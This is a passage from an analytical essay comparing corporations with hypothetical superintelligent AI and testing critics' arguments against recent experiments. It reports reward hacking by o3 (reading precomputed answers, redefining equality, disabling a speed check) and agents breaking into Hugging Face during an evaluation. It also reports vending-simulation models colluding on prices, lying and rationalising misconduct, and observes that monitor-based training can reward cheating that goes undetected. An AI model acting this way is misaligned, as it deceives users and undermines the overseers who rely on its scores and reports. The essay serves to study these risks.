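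To apply this to a company, suppose a town has ten units of resources to divide between a factory's output, x, and clean air, y. People's welfare is √x + √y, so each additional unit of either adds less welfare than the one before. The factory's owners care only about output.

| What happens | Output | Clean air | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company maximizes output | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| The town divides resources evenly | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
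| The company maximizes output, but clean air must be at least 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| The company spends one unit to get that rule repealed | 9 | 0 | 3.00 |

The even split is the best possible result. The rule recovers about 93 per cent of the loss, even though the company still maximizes only output and the legislators never worked out the ideal amount of clean air. This supports Chiang's view that regulation can do a great deal without changing the company's goal.

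But the rule works only if the company cannot remove it. Under the rule the company produces 7 units. If it uses one unit on a lobbying campaign that succeeds, it produces 9. Any successful campaign that uses less than three units is worthwhile for the company. The town then ends up worse off than if it had never passed the rule, because the lobbying has also used up resources.

The example also shows why a bad objective can look good for a long time. If the town starts with 1 unit of output and 9 of clean air, its welfare is 4. As the company expands, welfare rises until the split is even. It then falls, but drops below the starting point only once output passes 9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community,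 but they reward the system only for the first two. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two features the designers choose to reward.

In the factory example the damage has a limit, because the amount of clean air cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions under which pursuing any incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one of the features missing from the objective must be able to fall very far.

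Economists studied this problem in companies long before anyone studied it in AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that specifying rewards for an AI system is closely related to the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for an agent whose actions are hard to observe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 1975 management article on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B.

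Stross's point about revenue resembles a result in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which considers what happens when a designer slightly rewards a step toward a goal as if it were the goal itself. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal but must then wait about 100 turns before trying again, which averages about one point a turn. If the designer also gives the agent 5 points for every turn it spends at the step just before the goal, it does best by staying there permanently. The paper is about AI, but a company that set out to build good cars and now cares only about quarterly revenue has gone wrong in a similar way.

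Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the features missing from its objective as they are, as the clean air rule partly does. This is hard in practice because the list of things people care about is long and nobody knows all of it. The other is for the human to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever people currently care about most. This improves people's lives if the robot doesn't waste resources and some features matter more to people than others. But the robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must not interfere with their ability to revise its objective.

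Those two conditions match the two failures of regulation that Stross describes. In regulatory lag, the industry changes faster than the rules. The European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. In regulatory capture, the industry gains control of its regulator. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who headed the US Federal Communications Commission at the time. So companies already break both conditions some of the time. The case for fearing a superintelligence depends on whether it would break them more thoroughly.

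### Whether companies maximize anything

The theorems assume that the robot eventually pushes its score as high as it can go. Chiang's picture of a company that pursues one goal regardless of consequences implies something similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, thinks this picture describes companies badly. He explained why in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment and other subjects.

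According to Yudkowsky, companies sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, and sometimes as if their executives were too lazy to compete. An executive may pass up a profit because he fears being sued personally, or because of something else in his life. Outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and its share price may fall right after it does something stupid. Even Stross, who agrees with Chiang about much else, says that companies differ from the simple paperclip maximizer because they have several agendas at once, pursuing their stated goal of profit and expansion while also accommodating the wishes of whoever is in charge. He adds that the typical lifespan of a large American company fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, which suggests that such companies are not very good at preserving themselves.

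If they are right, Chiang overstated the likeness, but the imagined machine is no less frightening. In the factory example, a lazy company that stopped at 7 units of output would leave the town just as well off as a law would. Actual companies may do limited harm partly because they pursue their targets inconsistently. A machine that pursued the same target more consistently would be more dangerous.

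A paperclip maximizer is motivated by definition to turn everything within reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky lists this motivation as a difference from corporations, but an actual AI system could have several conflicting aims and pursue them as half-heartedly as a company does. It would then be no more dangerous than the company on this count.

Several other items on his list also assume a machine whose existence the critics doubt, and show how it would compare with a company if somebody built one. That is still enough to answer people who find the comparison reassuring. Yudkowsky rightly objects to the inference that superintelligence must be harmless because something like it already exists. The inference works only if the two are similar in the ways that matter.

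### Speed, copies and committees

A company can do many things at once, so it can get far more done in a week than any one person, but it cannot think faster than the people in it. A thousand employees can split up a long list of numbers to add, but when each step of a decision depends on the step before, extra employees don't help and often slow things down. A machine could handle a huge amount of work and also make each decision quickly.

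Speed makes the machine more dangerous than a corporation, because people restrain companies mostly by noticing what they do and responding before it is too late. Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can be too fast for this without surpassing human intelligence. People might understand how it was doing its task only long after it had finished, when their criticism would be useless.

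Copying makes the machine more dangerous too. A company that wants twice as many good engineers must find them, hire them and get them to understand one another, while the owner of an AI system needs only more computers. Whether the copies would cooperate perfectly, as Yudkowsky imagines, depends on their goal. If the goal is to make more paperclips, they have no reason to fight, but if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they might compete for the same computers. Copying also helps with safety, because developers can test one copy and learn something about all the others, but any flaw they miss will be in every copy.

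Companies are also limited in how well they can combine the minds they have. The introductory site AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between systems that think faster than people, systems that combine many minds, and systems that think better. Companies come closest to the second, though Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for something much more powerful than any existing group.

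Combining minds works well for some tasks and badly for others. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, Yudkowsky says, it could have done little better than to find its best player and let that person play. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from all over the world who chose their moves by vote.

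Adding people to a corporation improves its best ideas less and less. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If 100 people each come up with an idea independently, the best one will average about 125. With 1,000 people, it will average about 132. This overstates the benefit, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognize which idea is best. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators at first took one of its most important moves for a mistake, so a committee of experts might well have voted against it. *The UFAI among us* adds that companies are good at passing information down a hierarchy but poor at passing it up.

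A single machine with a better mind would be more dangerous because it would not have these limits. A company is also limited in how it can improve itself, since it can reorganize its departments but cannot redesign its employees' brains. Yudkowsky notes that very few companies have even set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A machine, by contrast, might be able to improve the algorithms it thinks with. How much more dangerous this would make it would depend on the size of the gains, which Cegłowski disputes.

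### Staff, law and rivals

A company can act only through people, and people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Yudkowsky observes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might balk at being turned into paperclips. The need for employees' cooperation protects against some harms much better than others. Employees will probably not help their company kill everyone, since that includes themselves and their families. They may well help it sell cigarettes, or car loans to people who can't afford them. Chiang's examples are all harms that employees did not prevent, and we can learn little from them about what employees would do if a company tried to destroy civilization.

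A machine that could carry out its plans without human help would have no staff to stop it, so it would be more dangerous than a company. Employees also know what a target is for. Somebody who earns a bonus for clicks understands that clicks are not the purpose of journalism, even if they chase clicks anyway. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that an AI model cannot distinguish its proxy from the task that the proxy approximates.

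Employees become a weaker safeguard as companies automate. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) considers the automation of corporations themselves, not just of their workers. Alexander compares the result to a strategy game in which players endlessly mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources. He admits that he probably went too far. But even a company that only replaced most of its staff with software would act a good deal faster than the corporations Stross calls "slow AI", and it would keep its profit target while losing many of the people who might have objected.

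The law restrains companies partly by threatening the people who run them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might benefit, but the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison for only part of the gain. A machine has no career or liberty to lose. Its developers still have a reason to be careful because courts can punish them, but punishment comes after the harm. The machine is therefore more dangerous than the company when the harm is too large to undo.

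Companies also face rivals, trading partners and governments as capable as they are. Whether a machine would depends on how far ahead of the others it gets. Several AI systems with similar abilities might keep one another in check as companies do, though competition also gives their developers a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky worries that a two-month lead could become enormous once the leading system thought and improved itself at electronic speed. Such a lead would make a machine far more dangerous than any company, but a smaller one might not.

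An AI system is less dangerous than a corporation in one respect, because it starts without a corporation's legal powers. Stross quotes Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in the 1790s and defined a corporation as a body that outlives its members and can own property, make contracts and exercise political rights. Stross says that over two centuries legal systems have adapted to suit corporations better than people. An AI system owns nothing, cannot sue anyone who switches it off, and has no legal right to lobby against a rule that protects clean air. To get these powers, it would have to deceive, persuade or work for somebody who already has them. A company that puts an AI system in charge of its money, contracts and lobbying gives it all of them at once.

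## Whether an intelligent system would question its own goal

A company that put an AI system in charge of its money and contracts might hope that the system, if intelligent enough, would notice when it was doing harm and stop. Chiang thinks a system that intelligent should do so. He used to find it odd that the machines in doomsday stories could solve problems no human could, yet never stepped back to ask whether what they were doing was a good idea, as almost every adult has done.

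Psychologists use "insight" to mean awareness of one's own condition, as when someone with a mental illness knows that they are ill. Chiang uses it more broadly, for stepping back in this way. He says that most people can do this and animals can't. He proposes it as "the best test of whether an AI is really engaging in human-level cognition", a test that Musk's strawberry picker would fail.

This part of Chiang's essay bears most directly on Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If a system clever enough to defeat humanity would also abandon a foolish goal, then the thesis is wrong about the machines that people fear.

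### Noticing and caring

Insight in Chiang's sense combines the ability to notice what you are doing with the ability to judge it by some standard. A man may be so absorbed in his work that he hasn't had dinner with his children for a month. If a friend points this out, he may change his ways, but only because he already loves his children.

The strawberry picker may have no such reason. It can notice that it is destroying civilization and ask whether this is a good idea, but if it cares only about strawberries, the answer is yes. Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't "in its or anyone else's best interests". He is right that the fields would be bad for everyone else, but to say they would be bad for the machine, he has to assume the disputed point that it has some interest besides strawberries.

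The technical reply starts from this difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander applied it to Facebook, which in a sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships, because it consists of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on it. A reader called Sniffnoy made a similar comparison with evolution. Natural selection gave people their desires because those desires tended to produce descendants, but someone who learns this doesn't feel obliged to have as many children as possible. Similarly, a machine could learn exactly what its designers intended and have no motive to do it.

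Matthew Gray, who wrote MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, describes an agent that can either write poetry or build a paperclip factory, and that ranks the two by how many paperclips it expects from each. Even if the agent fully understood an eloquent argument for poetry, it would still build the factory because it expects the factory to produce more paperclips.

Reconsidering the goal is also a plan, so the agent would rank it the same way. Suppose carrying on will produce a billion paperclips, and an honest review of the goal has an even chance of persuading the agent to give up paperclips. The review would then yield half a billion on average, so the agent would skip it. Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal for the same reason. The paperclip agent would still examine its own habits whenever that helped it make paperclips, so it could pass the half of Chiang's test that concerns noticing patterns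 in one's own behaviour.

Designers could give a machine a reason to question its plan, but only through its goal. Suppose a machine aims to do whatever its owner wants but is uncertain what that is. It assigns a 90 per cent probability to the owner welcoming another strawberry field, which would score 10 points, and a 10 per cent probability to the field ruining something the owner values, which would score −200. Planting at once would score 9 − 20 = −11 points on average. Asking first would score 9, because the machine would then plant only if the owner agreed. This machine would pause, as Chiang hopes, but making the original strawberry picker more intelligent would not make it do the same.

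### Complex minds and simple goals

Cegłowski doubts that a mind clever enough to be dangerous would have such a simple goal. Complex minds, he says, are likely to have complex motivations, and this may even be part of what intelligence means. His example is a robot in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that asks its inventor what its purpose is, learns that it was built to fetch butter, and stares at its hands in despair. Cegłowski expects that a paperclip maximizer would write poems about paperclips or argue about them on Reddit. He also suggests that anything much cleverer than a person might sink into despair or contemplation, so human-level intelligence could be a compromise rather than a stage on the way to something higher.

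Gray answers that high intelligence probably requires a complex understanding of the world, but that the goal itself can still be simple. His example is a corporation trying to maximize its net present value, which is what its expected future profits, less its costs, are worth today. The goal fits into a short formula, yet pursuing it takes a lot of organization and planning. Gray also accepts that engineers could build an AI whose goals change with time and circumstance, as people's goals often seem to. But complex goals need not be humane, and many tyrants in history had complicated inner lives.

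Cegłowski claims that a complex mind is unlikely to have simple goals. Gray shows only that it could have them, so the example of the corporation is not evidence of what kind of mind engineers will build. But Cegłowski supports his claim with little besides jokes. The butter robot is funny because it reacts to a lifetime of fetching butter like a person who had hoped to do other things.

Cegłowski also mentions a good reason to doubt his own view. When he describes the position he rejects, he says that nobody can persuade the machine to step outside its values, any more than he could persuade you that pain feels good. The comparison is sound, because people can study pain for years and understand exactly what it is for without coming to like it, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for that.

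### The idle roommate

Cegłowski argues that people make unwarranted assumptions about motivation when they expect any intelligent agent to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing except lie around, smoke marijuana and play the computer game *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski suggests that an AI might use its extraordinary powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

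The roommate shows that great intelligence can exist without ambition, but we would expect this if the orthogonality thesis were true, since his intelligence did not give him any particular goal. He is also an awkward example for Chiang, because he either never asked whether his way of life was a good idea or asked and decided that it was.

Gray agrees that people don't maximize anything, and he takes this as a hopeful sign that engineers might be able to build advanced AI for limited tasks. He doesn't expect them to get such systems by default, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Game theory, economics and AI all use mathematics that describes an agent getting as much as possible of something. A designer can tell a system to "pick as many strawberries as you can" without defining anything further, but "pick a reasonable number without going to too much trouble" requires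 definitions of "reasonable" and "trouble". Even with an exact target, such as the 32 paperclips in Bostrom's example, an agent might never stop counting.

Commercial incentives also weaken the argument from the roommate. Companies can profit from a system that solves more problems, faster and more reliably, but Gray saw no comparable profit in one that plays *World of Warcraft* perfectly and does nothing else. A laboratory whose new model behaved like the roommate would presumably retrain it. The roommate is therefore better evidence that a safe, unambitious machine could exist than that a company would sell one. Gray wanted researchers to define precisely what a limited task is, so that developers who wanted such a machine could build it.

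### The corporation as evidence for both sides

Gray used a corporation to show that a complex system can serve a simple goal, and eleven months later Chiang used corporations to illustrate a lack of insight. Chiang complains that capitalism doesn't reward executives for using their insight, which also explains how a system made of people with insight can act as if it had none.

This weakens his claim about machines. If companies are as narrow as he says, a system can dominate its markets, employ thousands of people who understand human values, and still not question its goal. Chiang could answer that companies are not intelligent in the relevant sense because they would fail his test of human-level cognition. But he also thinks these companies are dangerous, so failing the test does not make a system safe.

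His own example therefore supports the orthogonality thesis, but only up to a point. Real companies have several agendas at once, as Stross and Yudkowsky observed, and a firm that only maximizes its net present value is an idealization. A company's goals are also narrow partly because of outside pressure. Many of its employees would prefer to behave better, but the market penalizes them for it. A single mind might not be divided in this way, and Chiang could say that without such pressure its insight would override its goal.

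But training can similarly hold an AI system back from questioning its goal. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system tries different actions, and the training strengthens those that earn a high score. If the score leaves out whether an action was a good idea, the system gets no reward for asking, and Chiang's remark about executives applies to it almost word for word.

### What a trained system might absorb

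The critics now have a better answer, which neither gave in 2016 or 2017 because it depends on how engineers have built AI since. Bostrom's paperclip machine starts with a goal that programmers wrote into it. AlphaGo Zero, the system Chiang had in mind in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself and needed no human opinions. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who went too far and regretted it. To predict such writing well, the model has to learn the concepts of excess and regret, and it may learn some restraint as well.

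Gray ended his reply by listing five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One was that empathy, moral reasoning and restraint rely partly on specialized features of the human brain that general problem-solving doesn't need. If so, a general problem solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it. That was plausible when the most impressive AI played Go. But if the easiest way to build a general problem solver is to train it on what people have written, keeping human ideas about restraint out of it may be harder than including them.

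The philosopher Catherine Stinson argues in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on Chiang's philosophy, that a superintelligence must by definition be able to choose its goals and consider questions about values. She quotes Bostrom's 1998 definition, which includes "general wisdom". She also finds it puzzling that a machine could understand people well enough to talk them out of switching it off, yet not understand that they had enough paperclips.

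The machine would understand perfectly well what people want without having to share their goals, just as a con artist knows what the victim wants. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes wisdom, but a system that lacked it and still planned, invented and persuaded better than anyone alive would be just as dangerous.

Stinson is more convincing when she accuses believers of conflating two fears. One is that a superintelligence would choose its own goals and that these would conflict with "our values", and the other is that it would carry out silly orders without hesitation. These are different failures, and a remedy for one might not work for the other. She doubts that a machine's own values would be worse than ours, because people are kind to dogs, tolerate sparrows and protect gorillas even though it would be slightly cheaper to destroy their habitat for palm oil. The gorilla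 example offers only limited reassurance, because it is people who threaten the gorillas.

Stinson's most promising suggestion draws on Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people raise digital creatures from infancy. One caretaker reflects that it takes twenty years of experience to acquire the common sense of a twenty-year-old. Stinson suggests that if we had brought up an AI well, with rich experience of the physical and social world, we might come to trust it to make its own decisions, as parents do with a teenager. But the AI's good values would then come from its upbringing rather than from intelligence alone.

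### Models that exploited their tests

By 2025 researchers could look for the gap between knowing and caring in actual models. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave models software and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Some of the models got high scores by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the work, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

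In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the running test software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the program's speed properly. In another task, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any comparison between its answer and the right one would be true.

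METR then asked o3 whether it had followed the user's intention. For the graphics task, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks where it had also not done what users wanted, it reliably answered that it had.

METR ran o3 on one task with four different added instructions, 20 times each, and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

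METR had also paid people to do its tasks, paying more for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the same way. It admits that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few used them.

This result is awkward for Chiang's test. o3 cheated even though it could recognize, when asked, that the user didn't want this, and such recognition is a large part of what Chiang means by insight. METR asked only afterwards, so o3 may not have considered the user's wishes before it acted. In that case, a system can be capable of insight and not use it unless somebody asks, which is roughly what Chiang says about executives. METR also mentions a more innocent explanation, that a model may take such a task for a game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

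The rate of cheating varied by task and by model. On one research task, o3 cheated in every run METR generated, but it cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs across HCAST, a broader set of tasks. METR thinks the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because they let the model see the whole scoring function. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a LessWrong post that adapted several such tests, reports that o3 cheated by far the most, often even when told not to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7.

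That is encouraging for anyone who hopes models can learn restraint, but METR explains why it is hard to be sure they have. Developers can punish a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. This discourages cheating but also rewards cheating the monitor can't detect. A model that has learned to hide its cheating could then produce the same test results as one that has become honest.

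In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues looked for instrumental convergence by comparing models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models trained on people's judgements of their answers. They reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Extra copies would help with many goals besides money, so this is the kind of step that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. A few cases in an experiment designed to look for such behaviour don't show how common it is elsewhere.

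In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation did real damage when they broke into an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers. This case is closer to Musk's strawberry picker than Chiang's Uber example is, because no manager chose the harm. But the evaluation was testing the agents' hacking skills, so attacking computers was already part of their work. An agent with a different job might have been less inclined to do it.

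### A year in the vending machine business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested a goal closer to the one that worries Chiang. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest, and its main score is an average over five runs. Each model starts with $500, and only its final bank balance counts, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another. The instruction begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

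In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a new record at this, finishing with about $8,017 on average against $5,478 for the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its methods included price collusion and lying to customers about refunds, according to a list by Andon Labs quoted in the business magazine Inc. Futurism reported that the model wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after its cartel had pushed the price of bottled water up to $3.

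Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports no instance of the deception or power-seeking that the company had found in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often. It was also much worse at running the business, and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had.

Andon Labs says in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Fable 5, released in June, partly returned to the old habits. It lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The samples are small, and if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

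Fable 5's written reasoning is more revealing than the count. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor, and observed that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs found that Fable 5 rationalized its misconduct more than any other model it had tested. The model did examine whether its plan was a good idea, and it reached the right answer, but then it found a way around that answer. People do this too, and Chiang's essay doesn't consider that a clever mind might use self-examination to produce excuses.

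Other models behaved better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices in the Arena runs against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and it finished ahead of Fable 5. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude, writing "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Even Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it. These results support the critics' best answer, because the models have evidently learned human ideas about restraint and sometimes act on them.

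The motives are less reassuring. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, Andon Labs thought it was usually trying to avoid the consequences. In one case it wrote that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules, so I'll skip that". Andon Labs also speculates that Fable 5's limits depend less on how much harm an action would do than on how easily somebody could detect it, since soft deception is harder to spot than fraud. A model that behaves well for these reasons may stop doing so when detection seems unlikely.

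When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5 in July, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Within days, Andon Labs' results gave a different impression. Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182 when it ran the vending business alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that it also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Both findings can be true, because how often a model deceives people depends on the situations it meets.

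All these vending results come from a simulation, and the models often recognized it as one. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that cheats imaginary customers might treat real ones honestly, just as people who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie to their families. The simulation's instruction also encourages misconduct. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude run a real shop in its office for about a month. Anthropic asked for profits there too, but told the model to make them by stocking popular products.

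The vending tests also cover only part of Chiang's idea. The reasoning that Andon Labs quotes is about means, such as whether to fix prices or pay a refund, but Chiang wanted the machine to question whether its goal was worth pursuing at all. A model that runs a vending machine for a year has little reason to do that, because there is nothing wrong with selling drinks.

### "String theory for programmers"

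Cegłowski had a more general complaint about arguments of this kind. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", after the branch of physics known for elegant mathematics that experiments can't yet test. He thought it was fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". He said people could build crystal palaces out of pure reasoning, climb inside and pull the ladder up after them.

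Gray acknowledged that it was "a huge problem" that predictions about advanced AI are hard to test, and said MIRI tried to state its ideas precisely enough for other people to find the mistakes. Anyone can test a sandcastle by building it, he said, but a bad aircraft may kill the test pilot, so aircraft designers have to rely more on theory. He thought dangers to all of humanity were an extreme case of this, though researchers should still test whatever they could.

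Cegłowski's remark was mostly fair in 2016, and because he limited it to current technology, some of what came later doesn't count against it. Researchers can't test whether a machine would act on its understanding of what people want until they have a machine with that understanding. METR gives the example of an older AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and could not have known it was cheating, because it didn't understand what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play. Language models have some understanding of what people mean, so researchers can now study the question by experiment. METR could change one sentence of its instructions to o3 and count how often the model planned to cheat, and other researchers could repeat the test on other models.

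"Completely inaccessible" is therefore out of date as a description of AI risk in general, but still accurate for the most important case. None of these experiments involved a system that could defeat the people testing it, and a system that shows restraint in running a vending machine business may not do so when it has far more power and no one can stop it. Gray's comparison with aircraft applies fully here. Finding out whether a superintelligence would stop short of covering the Earth in strawberry fields would require building one, and if it did not stop, the experimenters might have no way to end the test.

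## Cegłowski's reasons to doubt that a machine could gain such power

Cegłowski doubts that the experimenters would be in much danger. A brilliant machine that cared nothing for people would still be harmless if it couldn't make them do what it wanted. In his talk, posted on Idle Words, he gives several reasons to doubt that intelligence brings this power, and several more to doubt that a machine could make itself much more intelligent than its makers. His "argument from Slavic pessimism" rests on his low opinion of the makers.

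Gray answered all of these objections for MIRI. He thought the dispute depended on five beliefs, two of which are relevant here. One is that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal. The other is that a machine could use this ability to improve itself, in a feedback loop with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years". Neither he nor Cegłowski had much evidence in 2017, but researchers have gathered some since.

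### Cats and emus

Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking, then one of the most brilliant people alive, could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, even if he had modelled the cat's behaviour and devoted his career to it. He expects readers to object that the example is unfair because Hawking was disabled, and replies that a new AI would be in the same position, since it would run on a server and have to talk to people to get what it wanted. If the gap in intelligence were large enough, he adds, the AI might understand people no better than people understand cats.

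Cegłowski argues that having a body might not help a machine much in gaining power. If Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly, wanted his cat to do something it resisted, he would have to grab it. Intelligence would not help him in that struggle, and the cat might do quite well. Cegłowski also gives the example of Australian soldiers who set out in the 1930s, with machine guns mounted on trucks, to kill emus and help struggling farmers. The emus scattered and avoided pitched battles, and by his account they won.

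Gray replied that for a machine "an internet connection is enough". With one, a program can trade shares, open an email account, make phone calls, hire staff, rent computers and copy itself onto them. If it needed to get a cat into a carrier, it could pay somebody to do it. He also thinks cats are the wrong comparison. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a machine could persuade, hire or blackmail them through text alone.

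One of Cegłowski's own stories counts against his doubt that a machine without a body could gain power by persuading people. In the same talk, he remembers driving home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracies. He sometimes pulled over under a streetlight because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned from this that he was "an incredibly persuadable person", though the radio host had reached him only by voice.

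Gray was right about the internet. Claude has run a real shop, and OpenAI's agents have broken into an outside company's computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was making 2.6 million public contributions a week to projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. In the story Cegłowski was mocking, the machine first has to talk people into connecting it to the internet. Companies connected their models without being talked into it, because a connected model is more useful.

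An agent that can work online is still a long way from controlling anything permanently. Somebody else pays for the computers it runs on, and the people it attacks can respond. The emus are relevant here because they could not be persuaded and only had to survive. Gray replies that repeated encounters favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. For mosquitoes, researchers have developed males that father only sons. The sons inherit the trait, so that the population eventually runs out of females.

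There are still plenty of rats. Gray thinks people could probably engineer a disease to kill them all but hold back because of what else it might do. The emus were protected in a similar way, because the army was there to help farmers and could hardly poison the countryside. A machine that didn't need the countryside would have no such reason to hold back. But nobody has seen a long contest between people and a more capable machine, and the histories of rats and emus are weak evidence about how one would go.

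### What the persuasion experiments found

Persuasion is easier to test than war. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with human or AI persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

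The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than randomly chosen online workers. No individual human reliably beat the models' average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

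In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the professionals increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Cegłowski was wrong that a program on a server would be as helpless as Hawking with his cat, but the way the models won partly supports him. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, although by then the debaters had also had two coaching sessions. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.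 The experiments don't settle Cegłowski's doubt that an alien mind could model people well enough to steer them, because a model that overwhelms people with claims doesn't need to understand them deeply.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and neither the AI's nor the humans' fundraising had a detectable lasting effect. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and persuading them to view a policy more favorably or donate 21 pence is much easier than persuading an engineer to hand over control of a factory.

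However, these were ordinary commercial models, and most participants talked to them only a few times. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations make the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention limits unrelated to a persuader's skill. A persuader has to reach its target, and websites may get better at checking who is human. People may also trust a friend or their own doctor more than any stranger, however fluent.

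### Woolly definitions

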